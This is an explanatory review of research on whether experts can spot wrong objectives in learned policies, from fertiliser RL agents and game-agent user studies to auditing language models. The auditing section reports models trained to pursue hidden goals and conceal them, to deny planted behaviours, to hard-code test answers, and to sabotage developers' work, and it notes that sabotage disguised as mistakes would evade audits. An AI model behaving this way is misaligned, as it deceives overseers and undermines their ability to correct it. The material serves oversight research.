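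In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) made this search faster. Their method estimates how much reward each situation leads to under the current tree, uses those estimates to search for a better tree, and repeats. They limited each tree to three consecutive tests, and so to at most eight leaves, and tried nine problems with 256 to 7,958 situations each. After an hour, SPOT had done better than the 2023 method on five problems and worse on four. On one of those four, it scored about −0.01, but it scored 0.64 when it started from the older method's solution. A small, readable tree can therefore behave badly because the search was poor rather than because the objective was wrong.

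The main reply to Rudin is that people can understand a policy's rules and still may not be able to tell from them what the policy is aiming for. One of SPOT's trees controls a tiger chasing an antelope around a grid. Xiong and colleagues describe its branches as cornering, pursuit and escape prevention, but the tree itself contains only coordinates and moves. Readers can supply the purposes because they know the reward is for catching the antelope.

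The aim of a fertiliser policy is harder to guess. The default reward in Gym-DSSAT is the nitrogen the plants take up minus half the nitrogen applied, with no penalty for each application. A policy that Gautron and colleagues trained on this reward averaged 5.7 applications a season, compared with three under the human rule. A perfectly readable decision tree of that policy would show every dose, but not that the reward didn't penalise each application. An agronomist could only guess that from the number of applications.

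This reply does not refute Rudin's argument, because she was concerned with whether an explanation accurately describes the model. It does mean that experts reviewing a readable policy still need separate evidence about its objective.

### Saliency maps, clips and counterfactuals

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect the policy's choice. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, measure how much the action probabilities change, and repeat across the image. For numerical readings, developers often use Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known one at a time.

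Suppose an invented policy applies 40 kg when maize is silking and the soil is moist, and nothing otherwise. Silking covers 40% of days and moist soil 50%, independently, so the average dose is 8 kg. Knowing only that the maize is silking raises the expected dose to 20 kg, and knowing only that the soil is moist raises it to 16 kg. When both are true:

**Silking = ½ × [(20 − 8) + (40 − 16)] = 18**

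**Moist soil = ½ × [(16 − 8) + (40 − 20)] = 14**

Together the scores account for the 32 kg of nitrogen above average. But they don't show that the policy requires both conditions, let alone whether it applies nitrogen for yield, profit or custom. Kohler and colleagues similarly criticize importance maps for showing which inputs affect a decision but not how the policy uses them.

Video clips show the policy in action. Nobody can watch every episode, so a program typically selects the moments where the policy's estimates for its best and worst actions differ most. This selection method has the same weakness as VIPER's weighting, because a harm that the reward omits can't make a moment look important. Each of AI 1's eight small doses might also matter too little to be selected, in which case an agronomist wouldn't see how many trips there were.

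A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the policy to choose another action. Saulières notes that such explanations are relatively rare in reinforcement learning. For example, on day 45 the fertiliser tree applies 35 kg if the field has already had 27 kg, but nothing if it has had 28 kg. An agronomist would ask why one extra kilogram cancels the whole dose. It is hard to choose which changes to show, because a policy that uses ten readings has a great many nearby alternatives.

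### Forecasts and written explanations

Programs like the one in Iowa already estimate future reward for every action. Developers can make the estimates more informative by training a separate one for each term of the reward, a technique known as reward decomposition. For AI 1's season, leaving out the daily discount, a perfect forecast in dollars per hectare would be:

| Crop value | Nitrogen | Leaching | Total |
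|---|---|---|---|
| +2,036 | −270 | −1 | 1,765 |

An agronomist might notice that there is no column for labour, and that a dollar is a suspiciously small charge for leaching. Of all these forms, this one comes closest to showing the objective. But the expert still has to notice what is missing, and would learn little beyond the reward formula except the size of each term. If the policy has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, the forecasts may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where the wrong goal matters.

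A language model can turn any of this into prose, including a statement of the policy's aim, but it may write what is generally true of the task instead of what is true of the policy. Kohler and colleagues discuss an earlier system in which a language model explained a game-playing policy made of polynomial equations. They suspect that such explanations draw more on the model's knowledge of the task than on any understanding of the equations. A language model describing the fertiliser tree could easily write that the tree matches nitrogen to the crop's needs at each growth stage, because agronomy textbooks recommend that.

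Developers can test a written explanation by asking people who haven't seen the policy to predict its actions from the explanation. Someone told only that the tree matches nitrogen to the crop's needs couldn't predict that it applies 35 kg on day 45 and nothing on day 46.

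## Experiments in which people must name or check an agent's goal

Most experiments on explaining policies ask people to predict the next action of an agent (a program that follows a policy). For example, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the explanations in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* helped people predict what an agent would do. But someone could predict every dose a fertiliser policy sets without noticing that its reward omits labour. A few researchers have instead trained agents on different rewards and asked people which goal each agent pursues. Others have asked people to read, choose or write the reward itself.

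### Four goals in one video game

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. The player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating one of the few energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them too. Each agent had a different reward:

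- **Eat dots:** 1 for each dot.
- **Eat pills and ghosts:** 1 for each energy pill and 1 for each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 for each time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each time step alive, so the best policy is to die as soon as possible.

The researchers recruited 100 people online from North America and the UK. Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants chose that agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

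| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right (of 100) | Confidence | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent at a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.98 | 3.23 |

If everyone had guessed, about five people in 100 would have got three or more right, so the text and the saliency maps did little or no better than guessing. The forecasts' 34.9% is too far above 25% to be luck, but most of the advantage came from one goal.

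The most successful explanation was a recording of what the agent did, so this result is better evidence for watching an agent than for explaining it. For a fertiliser policy, the equivalent would be showing an agronomist what the policy did in past seasons with similar weather.

### The agent that tried to lose

Of the four agents, the one trained to lose lives comes closest to having a badly wrong objective. With the videos, participants identified its goal in only 45 of about 100 answers. In 28 answers they thought its goal was to get pills and ghosts, and in 21 to survive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was that it was eating dots.

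An agent that runs towards a ghost may be hunting it or trying to die, and an agent that dies may just be bad at surviving. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. Participants therefore had to distinguish a strange objective from a sensible one pursued badly, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Forecasts raised accuracy on this agent to 50.5%, because it was the only one with negative rewards and participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. On the other three goals, accuracy with forecasts averaged about 30%. The minus sign would not help with a fertiliser policy, since any sensible reward for one combines income with costs.

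With text explanations, participants correctly identified the goal of the agent trained to survive in 46.5% of their answers about it. But they also chose "survive" in 32.5% of their answers about other agents, for a total of 144 of 400 answers. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.37. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than trying to die. A reviewer with the same bias would tend to assume that a policy's objective is sensible.

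Participants also confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. With the videos, 46 answers about the dot-eating agent named pills and ghosts, and only 41 named dots. The saliency maps misled people more consistently, as the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the neural network depended on different parts of the screen than participants expected.

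### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The table shows the share of answers that were correct at each level, combining the two lowest levels.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 38% of 37 | 49% of 92 | 56% of 213 | 60% of 58 |
| Forecast | 35% of 88 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 149 | 35% of 31 |
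| Text | 33% of 51 | 29% of 129 | 30% of 172 | 21% of 48 |
| Saliency map | 18% of 97 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 143 | 24% of 45 |

With the videos, more confident answers were more often right. With the text, Towers and colleagues report that more confident answers were less often right, but that trend depends on two small groups of answers. Participants got five of nine "very unconfident" answers right and ten of 48 "very confident" ones. Accuracy on the 343 answers in between stayed at 29% to 30%. A firmer finding is that participants were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 text answers, and only 28% of those were right.

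People's ratings of their own understanding were just as poor a guide to their accuracy. They rated the text almost as highly as the videos (3.50 against 3.56), although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the text. A developer who only asked users whether they understood would conclude that the two explanations were about equally good.

These figures show that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, but not that the explanations caused the confidence. Every question came with an explanation, so there is no comparison group. People who saw only a still picture of the game might have been just as confident.

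The experiment also differs from an expert review. The participants were laypeople, although knowledge of AI or of the game did not predict accuracy. They chose from a short list that always contained the right answer, whereas an agronomist looking for a forgotten cost has no such list. Each person answered only four questions per method, there were no attention checks during the task, and some participants wrote that they found the task or the explanations confusing. Participants also didn't have to judge whether a goal was wrong, which would have required knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

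### Earlier experiments with comparison groups

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study of 124 people with no background in AI. They studied an agent that chose what to attack in a simple tank game. A control group saw the agent's 14 decisions and the score, without explanations. The other groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing the predicted future reward of each type, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the control group.

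Eight participants also described a fault in the agent's forecasts, and all of them were among the 60 or so who had seen the reward bars. The forecasts for attacks on enemies included large penalties for harming the agent's own side. The agent had sometimes hit its allies when acting at random during training, and its estimates still reflected those accidents. The fault was hard to see in the agent's behaviour, because the agent appeared never to attack an ally if it had another choice.

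Of these game experiments, this one came closest to exposing a wrong objective. About one in eight of the participants who saw the bars described a real fault in their own words, without being given a list to choose from or asked to look for faults. However, the fault was in the agent's estimates rather than its objective.

More explanation did not always help participants predict the agent's next move. In three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. Participants who saw both kinds also spent longer on each decision, and some complained that there was too much to take in.

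Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested similar reward bars with 127 people watching a driving simulation and 159 watching Pacman. Everyone saw scenes of the agents, chosen either at random or for their importance, and half the groups also saw reward bars. Participants then compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and stated which one the agent prioritized. The baseline group saw random scenes without bars, so no group judged the agents without seeing them act.

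The bars improved accuracy in both games, but choosing important scenes helped overall only in Pacman. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, a small difference that was hard to see in its driving. Without bars, participants' success rate for this agent was 18% with random scenes and 26% with important ones. With bars, the rates were 44% and 55%.

The bars made this task much easier because each one is labeled with a term in the reward. A penalty that the developers forgot to include would have no bar, so the result does not show that people would notice the omission. Septon and colleagues also suggest that the bars may have suited their task too well.

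In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested altered game images as counterfactual explanations. They trained three Pacman agents, one to seek blue ghosts, one to seek power pills and one to avoid dying. All participants saw each agent's moves in five scenes and named the objects that mattered most to it. The control group, which saw no counterfactual images, averaged 0.80 out of 3, compared with 1.18 for a group shown images from an older method and 1.65 for a group shown images from the researchers' new method.

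Part of this gain may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They recruited 30 people per group and dropped some, including anyone who never looked at a counterfactual image. That rule could not apply to the control group, which kept all 30 people. The group with the new images kept 23, and those 23 may have been more careful on average.

Participants also chose which agent they would want to play for them, either to score points or to survive. Neither kind of image improved their choices. Huber and colleagues note that the task requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. People often assume that the longest-surviving agent will score the most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. An agronomist might do better with a fertiliser policy because they would have the domain knowledge that these participants lacked.

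| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Describe how the agent decides | No explanation | Only maps and bars together beat it |
| Septon and colleagues | 127 and 159 | Say which of two rewards the agent puts first | Random scenes | Bars helped in both games |
| Huber and colleagues | 81 | Name the object that matters most | Scenes without counterfactuals | 0.80 rose to 1.18 or 1.65 out of 3 |
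| Towers and colleagues | 100 | Choose the goal from four | None | 22.5% to 53.0% correct |

In the studies with comparison groups, people's ratings often did not rise when their answers improved. Huber and colleagues' control group was significantly more satisfied than the group with the older images (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), and the new images did not raise satisfaction. Septon and colleagues found no substantial differences in confidence or satisfaction. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people more accurately answered questions about how several agents worked together when they had a new kind of summary, but they showed only a limited preference for it.

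These results don't fit the hypothesis that explanation mainly raises trust. In Huber and colleagues' study, people understood the agents better but were no more satisfied with the explanations. However, satisfaction with an explanation is different from trust in the agent, and participants in these games had nothing at stake if the agent was bad.

### What people can miss when they watch

Video did best in Towers and colleagues' experiment, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows that letting experts watch a policy in action would fail for some tasks. The researchers used language models to write rewards for simulated robots. Two of the researchers then watched videos and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own scores for a robot arm doing jobs such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for robots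 assisting a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, just as leaching is hard to judge from a list of fertiliser doses.

The humanoid robots had the opposite problem, a fault that was obvious on video but did not lower their scores. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers also wrote policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, both involved in the research. But the examples suggest that experts need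 both video of the behaviour and measurements of what the video cannot show.

### Reading the reward instead

The most direct way to find an error in an objective is to show people the reward. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah proposed comparing ways of doing this, because people can teach a robot better when they see what it has learned incorrectly. In their experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), stating the reward directly worked well however complex it was. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more effort to read. For complex rewards, simplified summaries reduced that effort and helped people understand the reward better than any other approach except stating it directly.

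Understanding what a reward contains is easier than predicting what a policy will do to maximise it. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had to set just four numbers. One of them chose:

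| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The policy that maximises this reward stays beside the water and drinks forever, even though the values look sensible, with the best state earning the most and the worst state the least. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10 points. It then walks nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, and loses 9 points. Walking back earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points if the agent doesn't become thirsty again on the way. The whole trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step, while staying at the water earns 0.3 for every step on which the agent isn't thirsty.

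The participant had ranked the states by how good they seemed, without adding up the rewards over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Of the 30 participants, 16 wrote a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, so testing only that easy layout would have missed most of the errors. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of it.

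Someone reviewing another person's reward could easily make the same mistake, because each number looks reasonable on its own. A reward in dollars may be easier to check, because agronomists are used to adding up costs over a season and would probably notice if a budget had no line for labour.

Reviewers also need access to the full reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars and found that only one thoroughly described its reward and the related settings. The researchers had to ask the authors for the missing details.

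### A score for comparing rewards with an expert's judgement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, looked for a way to use an expert's knowledge without asking the expert to read a formula. The expert ranks some examples of behaviour from best to worst. A program then calculates how much reward each example would earn and compares the two rankings, pair by pair:

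**Score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))**

P is the number of pairs in the same order under the reward and in the expert's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs. The reward orders five the way most people would and one the other way, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

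The same method can reveal the missing labour cost in the Iowa plans. Consider a farmer who pays $13.05 an acre for each application and cares only about income, and a reward that counts just crop value and nitrogen:

| Ranking | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without labour | AI 4 | AI 2 | AI 3 | AI 1 | Expert |
| Farmer | AI 3 | Expert | AI 4 | AI 2 | AI 1 |

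Five of the ten pairs agree and five disagree, so the score is zero. AI 3 and AI 1 are almost tied under the reward, and swapping them would change the score to −0.2. In all five pairs that disagree, the farmer prefers the plan with fewer applications, which suggests what is wrong. The farmer could expose the error this way without seeing the reward.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score by asking 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water game. When participants could read only the rewards, they chose the one that produced better policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and more than half did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% of the time when they had the score, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart comparing the rankings.

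However, the "expert" ranking in this experiment came from the game's true performance measure, so it was correct by design. The result shows that people can use a reliable score, but not that real experts can supply the ranking needed to produce one. If a farmer ranked plans by habit, a good reward would get a low score. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that a narrow set of examples may miss errors that appear elsewhere.

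A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a real person's judgements. In it, 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better video in each of 148 pairs. Six participants saw the score and five did not. Policies trained on the first group's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group's. The difference was statistically significant, but with such small groups one or two people could account for much of it. The researchers gave all participants a list of features and assumed it was complete, so participants could correct a wrong weight but did not have to find a missing feature.

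### When the reward does not describe the policy

None of these experiments gave one group the reward and another the policy and asked both to find the same error. Reading the reward is probably better for finding a missing cost, because an absence is easier to notice in a list of terms than in a season of doses. To find a wrong weight, readers need to see what the reward leads to, since even practitioners often misjudge this from the numbers.

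Reading the reward can also give the wrong idea of what an agent will do. In Septon and colleagues' Pacman game, an ordinary dot was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost at least 20. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on the dots because there were so many of them, though a reader might expect it to go mainly for ghosts. The researchers had to observe the agents' estimates and actions over several full games before they could say what each one preferred.

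The training method matters as well. Booth and colleagues used the same reward to train agents with two standard learning algorithms. Over 5,000 games, agents trained with one algorithm averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, while the others averaged 107. A reviewer who read only the reward would have no reason to expect the second result.

Reading the reward does not help people find goal misgeneralisation, where the program learns a wrong goal from a correct reward. Wang and colleagues' reward included a nitrogen charge, but people could not have told from it that the 1999 policy would apply far too much fertiliser in hotter weather, whether or not a wrong goal caused this. The fault in Anderson and colleagues' tank game shows that forecasts can sometimes reveal what an agent has wrongly learned even when its behaviour looks normal.

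The experiments with game agents did not test whether people can recognise a learned goal that differs from the training reward. Towers and colleagues marked an answer correct if it matched that reward. If an agent had learned a different goal, a participant who recognised it could not have reported it, and the closest answer on the list might have been marked wrong.

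## Audits of language models trained with a planted goal

A language model is a learned policy whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. Developers train it to imitate large amounts of writing and then usually adjust it by trial and reward. Unlike a fertiliser policy, it can answer questions about itself, though its answers may be false.

Researchers use auditing games to test whether inspecting these models reveals their goals. One group plants a goal in a model, so the correct answer is known, and another group tries to identify the goal. The auditors have to describe the goal themselves, whereas the people judging game agents could often pick it from a list.

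Researchers usually plant the goal by training the model on examples of the behaviour or on documents that describe it. This leaves no faulty reward formula to read, so auditors have to examine the policy itself or the material it learned from, as with goal misgeneralisation.

### One motive behind dozens of habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked teams of human auditors to find a goal planted in a language model. They had trained the model to pursue high reward scores at the expense of what the scores were meant to measure, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

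Four teams are too few to show which tools helped teams succeed, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Interpretability tools, for reading the model's internal activity, and a search engine for its training data were key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

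A later experiment, in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), helps to separate the two kinds of tool. It uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor has to find the single motive behind them. Earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors trace the habits to the training data that caused them. Without access to that data, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with those tools.

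A natural language autoencoder raised this to between 12% and 15%. It consists of two more copies of the model. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. The descriptions sometimes include details that were never in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods.

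An explanation of the model's internal activity can therefore reveal a hidden motive without the training data, but in this game it failed to do so at least 85% of the time. For a fertiliser policy, the closest equivalent to the training data is the reward formula and the simulator. An agronomist who sees only an explanation of the finished policy is in the same position as the auditors who had no access to the training data.

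### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether success in one auditing game would carry over to others. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and invented citations, in copies of the same language model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

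| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation and internal adjustment towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many answers that the tool had started for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many plain texts continued by the model | 58.0% |

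The three best tools had a second language model write a wide range of prompts and collected the target's outputs, without looking inside the target. The last of the three found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents, probably because continuing a plain text is close to how those models were trained. The gains were much smaller for models trained on example conversations. In both this study and Anthropic's game, auditors did best when they could recover some of the model's training material.

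Interpretability tools raised agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against admitting the behaviour. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that how well interpretability works on a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. A tool's success on one planted goal is therefore weak evidence that it would find a goal that arose by accident.

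Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which splits internal activity into features and labels each in words, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grew increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The automated tester's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

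Agents that read summaries also asked the target about a third as many questions as agents that could only talk to it, and half of those that read summaries used their questions to ask about ideas from them. This resembles overreliance, although the readers were AI agents and the summaries were often accurate. An agronomist with a well-written account of a policy might likewise run fewer checks.

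### When the model's account is missing or false

If a model truthfully states its rule when asked, an auditor who has an interpretability tool may succeed without needing it. To separate the tool's contribution from that of the model's own explanations, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model learned a randomly chosen decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and a third were not trained to give reasons.

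The auditor was again a language model. It saw ten of the audited model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Auditor's information | No reasons (% correct) | True reasons (% correct) | False reasons (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
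| Decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | **81.8** | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | **79.7** | 79.4 | **78.7** |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees that fit the ten decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model gave true reasons for its decisions, asking for them worked best. When its reasons were missing or false, the best tools were gradients, which measure how much a small change in each field would shift the decision, and relevance patching, a related method that estimates each field's contribution. The other interpretability tools helped the auditor little or not at all.

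The method in the last row of the table used no language model and did not look inside the network. It only assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree. For models that gave false reasons, it worked practically as well as relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to expect can therefore help as much as looking inside the network, which is encouraging for domain experts as long as their expectations are right.

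Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

**Gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)**

Here, accuracy means the accuracy of the best possible auditor, and I is the information about the model's next decision that the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows from the examples and the stated reasons. If the examples and reasons already determine the decision, I is zero and no tool can improve the auditor's accuracy.

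Naming the right fields matters more for finding a wrong objective than predicting decisions does. Zhong and colleagues scored auditors' lists of fields by doubling the number of correct fields and dividing by the total of the number listed and the number in the true rule. An auditor who names four fields, two of them correct, when the rule has three scores 4/7, or 57%. True reasons raised the average score from 60.1% to 80.5%. False reasons lowered it from 64.2% to 56.2%, while relevance patching raised it to 75.6% for the same models.

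The auditor was thus worse at naming what mattered with a false account than with no account. This harm was smaller than the benefit of a true account, perhaps because the auditor could check the reasons against ten real decisions. Someone who read only the false reasons would have had nothing to check them against.

Even in this simple setting, complicated rules were hard to recover. For models that used four fields and gave no reasons, every method produced predictions that were only 57% to 61% correct. The rules also had no purpose behind them, so recovering one did not test whether an auditor could find a model's aim.

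### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, moved from planted behaviours to ones that arose on their own. They looked for surprising answers in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts and collected new answers to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma had to explain a short program that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 answers.

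They then asked AI agents to predict whether an edit like this would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted goals, but none improved the predictions here. The result was the same for agents built on models from three companies.

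Tools like these can show what a model represents without showing why it acts. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the researchers edited and the behaviour that changed. But when an edit did change behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of cases. Zhong and colleagues had found something similar in *Pando*, where the less successful tools' scores depended much more on which field the tool was describing than on whether the model's decision used that field.

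Misreading a program is a mistake rather than a wrong goal, so the tools may still be able to reveal goals despite this result. But the result supports rerunning the policy under changed conditions, where possible, over predicting its behaviour from an explanation. Rerunning a fertiliser policy in a simulator takes little effort.

Language models may become harder to question, which makes tools for reading their internal activity more important. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written part may miss problems (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including ways to monitor internal activity.

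### Reviewers who know that a fault may exist

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so there were no sound models for an agent to flag by mistake. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and two sound models that had no such training. An automated system tested all five, and a researcher who audits Anthropic's new models had two hours to judge them from the results.

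The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. The automated system's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The system had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but omitted it when summarising thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Experts who receive only a summary of a policy could miss rare faults for the same reason.

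Five models are too few to measure the auditor's skill precisely. An auditor who catches 80% of faulty models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones would classify all five correctly about a third of the time. The sabotaging models also did not try to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that sabotage that looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

The auditors in all these games were AI specialists, or AI agents with specialist tools, and they knew that something might be wrong. None of the studies compared them with auditors who had no warning, so the effect of the warning is unknown. A warning could make reviewers more likely to flag any policy, better at telling faulty policies from sound ones, or both.

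The reliability of a reviewer's flag also depends on how common faults are. Suppose again that the reviewer flags 80% of faulty policies and 20% of sound ones. If three policies in five are faulty, as in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, about 86% of the flagged policies will be faulty. If only one in twenty is faulty, the figure drops to 17%. A reviewer who expects faults to be rare therefore has good reason to dismiss a vague suspicion that an auditor would follow up.

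An agronomist usually sees a finished policy from developers who believe it works. Nobody has told the agronomist that it contains a fault, and there may be no time set aside to look for one. But the agronomist has knowledge that the auditors didn't need. It takes some experience of farming to see that eight trips across a field are too many, whereas anyone can see that chocolate doesn't belong in every recipe.

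Researchers could measure the effect of a warning by showing agronomists both sound policies and policies with planted errors, such as a missing labour cost. They would tell half the agronomists that some policies might be faulty, then compare the two groups' hits and false alarms.

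## Experiments with doctors given wrong advice and an explanation

The most carefully controlled experiments on how experts respond to wrong AI advice come from medicine. Researchers gave doctors deliberately wrong advice, usually with an explanation, and recorded what the doctors then prescribed or diagnosed. Some of these experiments were based on a treatment policy that a computer had learned from hospital records, the nearest medical equivalent to the fertiliser plans.

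### A sepsis policy rewarded for survival

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Badly wrong doses of either can be fatal, and nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient.

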